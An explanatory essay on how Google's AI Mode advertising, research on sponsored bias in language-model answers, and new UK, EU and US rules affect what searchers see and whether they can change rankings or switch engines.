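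AI Mode has so far earned less, and in October 2026 Google gave this as one reason for slower growth in search revenue, according to *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026). The same week, Google announced adverts in AI Mode for ten more countries and adverts on follow-up questions in the United States, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described a single answer with four sponsored placements. Google may have planned these adverts well before the revenue results came out, but it clearly needs revenue.

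Some of the new adverts look much more like part of the answer than the old ones did. Browser Media's *Ads in AI Mode and GML 2026 highlights* describes a format called Highlighted Answers, which can put an advertiser's app into the list of recommendations when someone asks AI Mode for the best language-learning apps. The advert is labelled "Sponsored" and comes with what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", a description of the product by its Gemini model. The advertiser doesn't write the description, but Google, which provides it, also sells the advert. A searcher may reasonably wonder whether the sponsored app would have made the list without payment.

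Advertising could also affect the wording of an answer. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, according to probabilities. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts these probabilities as the model writes, so that sponsored content fits naturally into the text. If a model has a 20% chance of naming a brand and an advertising system triples the odds, the chance rises to about 43%. Nobody could detect this by reading one answer, because the model might have named that brand anyway. This is a research method, and there is no evidence that Google uses it.

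*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that users could remove a bias towards sponsored products in all twelve language models it tested by adding an instruction of about thirty tokens, or roughly two dozen words. This is the strongest case for optimism about AI-written answers, since no ranking control could do the same. But users have to suspect the bias before they think of writing the instruction, and it did not work for harmful sponsored products.

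The twelve models were not running Google's advertising system, so these tests don't show whether a paid placement changes the unpaid part of an AI Mode answer. To test this, an advertiser such as a vacuum cleaner maker could switch its campaign on and off on randomly chosen days. Researchers could ask AI Mode the same questions throughout and compare how often the unpaid recommendations included the company's machines when the campaign was on and when it was off.

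## What the law now requires search engines to show and offer

Outsiders need experiments like this because Google publishes little about how it ranks any particular page. New laws and rulings require search engines to explain more, and some aim to make it easier to switch to another engine. So far they do a little to help the woman with the long-haired cat see why a page ranks where it does or switch engines, and very little to let her change the order of results. This is mainly because regulators wrote them to protect websites and rival companies.

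### The UK's fair ranking requirement

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search. The status lets the CMA set rules for Google, but Search Engine Journal points out that it is not a finding that Google broke the law. On 17 June 2026 the CMA used this power to impose a fair ranking requirement. Google has until 17 December to comply, and the rules last until October 2030 unless the CMA changes them.

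Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must rank organic results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". It may not take into account whether a site's owner:

- advertises on Google or has another commercial arrangement with it;
- has refused to let Google use the site's content in its AI features;
- has exercised legal rights against Google.

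Google must also judge its own services by the same criteria as equivalent services from other companies. It can depart from this rule for up to six months after launching a new feature, while it works out where the feature belongs on the page.

Google already promises in its *Our Honest Results Policy* that advertisers get no boost in the ranking. The requirement makes that promise a legal duty, so if Google has been keeping it, the cat owner will notice no difference.

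The CMA did not define "objective", although some companies had asked for criteria that outsiders could verify. In its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, the CMA replied that the plain meaning is clear enough. Counting how often the word "quiet" appears on a page is objective and treats every site alike, but it doesn't show whether a vacuum cleaner is quiet. The rule forbids some unfair reasons for a ranking but doesn't broaden what counts as relevant.

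The requirement covers organic results in AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as ordinary links, but it does not cover adverts or how much space they take up. In an AI Mode list with one sponsored app, it would apply to every recommendation except the sponsored one. If Google shows four adverts instead of two above an independent noise test, the test moves down the screen, but the requirement doesn't apply because the test is still the first organic result. Several companies asked the CMA to include adverts, and some argued that adverts and organic results were becoming hard to tell apart. The CMA answered that it had seen no new evidence for a wider scope, though it may still propose separate rules on transparency in search advertising.

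Google also has to publish how it ranks organic results and give notice of important changes.

| Kind of change | Minimum notice | The CMA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Site owners can act to avoid its effects | 30 business days | The policy on rented pages; a ban on pages that interfere with the browser's back button |
| Google can explain it, but owners can't take specific action | 15 business days | The introduction of BERT, a language model that helps interpret queries |
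| Minor everyday improvement | None | |

Most of the 4,781 changes that Google made to search in 2023 would probably fall into the last row.

The new complaints procedures are open to publishers, meaning anyone who puts content on the web, but not to people who only use search. If Google's staff demote a site by hand, its owner can ask Google to reconsider and should normally get a proper answer within 14 business days. Publishers can also report that a change is harming a UK market. If at least 50 of them do so within 30 business days, Google must pass their feedback to the CMA. Separate sites count as separate publishers even when one company owns them, so a company with 50 sites could reach the threshold alone.

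### What Google's ranking hub tells searchers

On 24 November 2026, about three weeks before the UK deadline, Google opened a "ranking hub" on Search Central, its website for site owners. The hub contains explanations of the ranking systems, notices of coming changes, a status page and ways to send feedback (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control*). It also describes a new appeal route for the UK (Southern, 2026, *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates*).

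A page of principles in the hub says that Google designed search to organise information "in a way that is helpful and relevant". It also says that users come first, that Google's systems work consistently across types of result, and that Google tests its changes rigorously. These principles wouldn't help the cat owner work out why a shop ranks above a noise test.

Advance notice is more concrete. Google used the hub to announce its December core update, a broad change to its ranking, before releasing it. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google preannounces December 2026 core update* that the update will affect longer and more complex queries and personalised results. If Google gives the UK's minimum notice of 15 business days, the update can't start there before 15 December. The cat owner's long query may well be among those affected. She can now find out that the ranking is about to change,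 but she can't refuse the update or compare the old and new rankings side by side.

Site owners can report problems with an update using the hashtag Google assigns to it. Google uses these reports to look for widespread faults, not to decide appeals from single sites. When Google earlier sent the CMA a list of what it already published about ranking, the list also included "guidance specifically for websites" on how to improve their position.

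Google tells searchers in *How results are automatically generated* that their location, past searches and settings affect what they see, so "football" brings up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and something else in London. It also says that more accessible pages may do better when other things are roughly equal, which suggests that ease of use mostly breaks ties. This explanation covers results in general. The coloured bars that Ramos and Eickhoff tested showed how much each word of a query had contributed to a particular result. The UK requirement doesn't oblige Google to offer anything like these bars.

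### Does disclosure help spammers?

Google has good reason not to publish every detail of how it ranks pages. Suppose it wants to reward reviewers who test machines themselves, and it uses photographs that appear nowhere else as a proxy for testing. If Google announces only that it wants original tests, honest reviewers can carry on testing, while spammers have to guess how Google identifies original tests. If it also reveals the proxy, spammers can take their own photographs of machines they haven't tested. Searchers, whom the disclosure is partly meant to help, would then get worse results.

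Google asked the CMA not to make it disclose proxy signals or anything else that could lead to manipulation, and the CMA largely agreed. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* require Google to give the objective of a change to its main criteria but not the proxies behind it. Google may also leave out information that could help people manipulate results, and commercial information whose release might significantly harm its business. When it withholds something for commercial reasons, it must tell the CMA what it left out and why. The notes don't require this for information withheld to prevent manipulation, though the CMA can use its legal powers to demand that information.

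The CMA wants Google's explanations partly to help publishers detect discrimination, but these exemptions make that harder. If a reviewer's noise tests fall in the results after an update "to reward original testing", she can't tell whether Google's proxy missed her tests or Google treated her unfairly. An independent auditor could have examined the confidential signals without publishing them. The CMA had proposed an independent audit of Google's compliance at the start, which several publishers supported and Google called unnecessary and inefficient. The CMA dropped the idea and will rely at first on Google's own plan and reports, although it can still commission an expert if it has concerns.

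Advance notice can also give spammers more time. Google argued that delays would expose people to spam and malware for longer. The CMA had originally proposed 30 business days' notice for all important changes, but it halved this for changes that site owners can't act on. New rules against spam still need the full 30 business days, or about six weeks, because honest owners need time to comply. Until then, searchers will keep encountering the offending pages. Google seems willing to tolerate this, since it gave two months' notice of its ban on pages that interfere with the back button.

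Article 5 of a 2019 EU regulation on how platforms treat businesses requires search engines to publish, in plain language, the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. They may withhold their algorithms and any information that would "with reasonable certainty" let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. The CMA's exemption for announcements is easier to invoke, because almost any fact about a ranking could help some spammer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the EU regulation as part of a plan to simplify digital law.

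Some explanations would help a searcher without helping spammers. If Google told the cat owner that a shop ranked high because she had visited it before, the shop couldn't use that to rank higher in anyone else's results. General disclosure rules don't produce explanations like this because they cover how the engine treats all pages, not why one person sees a particular result.

### Are fair rankings better for searchers?

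Even if Google treats all publishers fairly, searchers may not get better results, because the owner of a padded review wants it to rank well even when the cat owner does not want to read it. The CMA replies that consumers should have more confidence that Google ranks pages by relevance and quality. It also expects businesses to spend less on coping with Google's changes, which could lead to better products or lower prices, and expects those changes to distort other markets less.

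More confidence in a ranking is a benefit only if the ranking deserves it. The Glasgow participants had a lot of confidence in a list that researchers had tampered with. Businesses' savings might reach the cat owner as a cheaper vacuum cleaner, but the manufacturer could also keep the money.

Google objected that the CMA had too little evidence for these benefits. The CMA answered that it had considered the evidence carefully. It also calculated that an increase of less than 0.01% in the value of Google's search service would be enough for the benefits to outweigh the costs. If British users valued the service at £10 billion a year, an invented figure, that increase would be under £1 million. The threshold is low because the rules cost little, so it isn't evidence that they will improve anyone's results.

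The CMA must keep reviewing how effective the requirement is, but nobody who responded to its consultation proposed a specific way to measure this. It plans to ask Google and others affected for their views. It could also ask a sample of searchers, before and after the requirement takes effect, what they had wanted and whether they found it. Any change in their answers could have other causes, but the CMA would learn more about searchers this way than by counting publishers' complaints.

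Publishers and searchers sometimes want the same thing. If an independent reviewer buys no adverts and keeps her noise tests out of AI answers, Google is not allowed to demote her for it, so the cat owner can still find the tests among the links. Separately, on 3 June 2026 the CMA required Google to give publishers controls to keep their content out of its generative AI. Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately and give users a clear way to reach them. Of all the UK rules, this one may help searchers most directly, because it lets them check where a claim came from. But AI answers may get worse if many good reviewers opt out.

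When publishers' and users' interests conflict, the CMA says it will only look for ways to reduce any harm to either group, and will not question the purpose of a ranking change. An early test will be the policy on rented pages, which the CMA intends to discuss with Google.

### Turning off profiling in the EU

EU law gives searchers their clearest right to change a ranking. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to offer, for each recommender system they use, at least one version that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using their personal data, for example by predicting their interests from their past searches. An engine counts as very large if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission put Google Search and Bing in this category in April 2023.

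This right is useful when personalisation gets the user's goal wrong. If the cat owner is shopping for her father, she can stop her own history from influencing the results, but she then gets a standard ranking rather than one that suits him. The law entitles her to turn off that one input, but gives her no say over how noise, price or independence affects the ranking. Google lets people turn personalisation off, though their location can still affect what they see.

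The switch may also change less than people expect, since personalisation gave only a small gain when Teevan and colleagues tested it. Today's engines have far more data about their users, but if they still personalise most queries lightly, most results will look much the same with the switch on or off.

Article 27 of the same Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Where there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, which fits a social network better than a search engine. But Article 38 applies "in addition to" Article 27, so very large search engines arguably have to follow both. Even then, Article 27 would not require them to build new controls.

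The Digital Markets Act forbids Google from ranking its own services more favourably than competitors'. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million over its search results and ordered it to stop breaking the law in nine services. The fine was 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Unlike the UK requirement, the decision did not cover AI Overviews. Searchers may now see rival comparison services higher up, but they can't choose how much weight the ranking gives those services.

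### Moving to another search engine

People who can't change a search engine's ranking may still be able to switch to another engine. In September 2026 the CMA published a revised plan for a choice screen, a page on which Android and Chrome users would pick their default search engine. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the screen would have 12 places, some of which could go to AI assistants. Chrome users on desktop computers and iPhones could not skip it, and would get a trial period of at least a week. The CMA published the consultation responses on 26 October, including those from Google, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, and was still analysing them, according to its consultation page, *Google’s general search services* (2026).

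The trial period may matter more than the choice screen. Allcott and colleagues found Google users far more likely to switch to Bing after being paid to use it for two weeks than when simply asked to choose. A shorter, unpaid trial would probably attract fewer people, but it addresses the right problem, which is that people don't know what the alternatives are like. People would still be choosing between companies, not ranking criteria. Someone who wants to block shops from her results would already have to know which engine allows it.

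The CMA imposed a data portability requirement on the same day as the fair ranking one. It requires Google to let people send their search data to authorised companies, such as rewards platforms, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*. Google had three months to comply, until mid-September. In principle, the cat owner could take her search history to a new engine so that it wouldn't have to learn her habits from scratch. But her history won't include the thin walls if she never typed that. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, the CMA suggested uses such as "more relevant shopping deals" and cashback, so companies may be keener to sell her things than to improve her results.

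In the United States, the remedies for Google's monopoly also rely on competitors. The court's September 2025 opinion barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, but let it keep paying for default placement. Google must share click data and some of its index. It must also offer to syndicate search results and text adverts to qualified competitors, which can show them on their own pages while they develop their own technology. The court declined to order choice screens.

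A competitor could use syndicated results to run an engine with fewer adverts or with ranking controls. The licence terms would determine whether it could reorder Google's results, and, like PURESearch, it could work only with the pages it received. Shared click data would help it build its own ranking. But people made those clicks on lists Google had ordered, so unless the competitor corrects for position, it will copy some of Google's mistakes.

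Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states filed their own appeal in February. If Google gets the monopoly ruling overturned, its American duties to share data and syndicate results will end too. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines access to ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, so European competitors would keep that right whatever the American courts decide.
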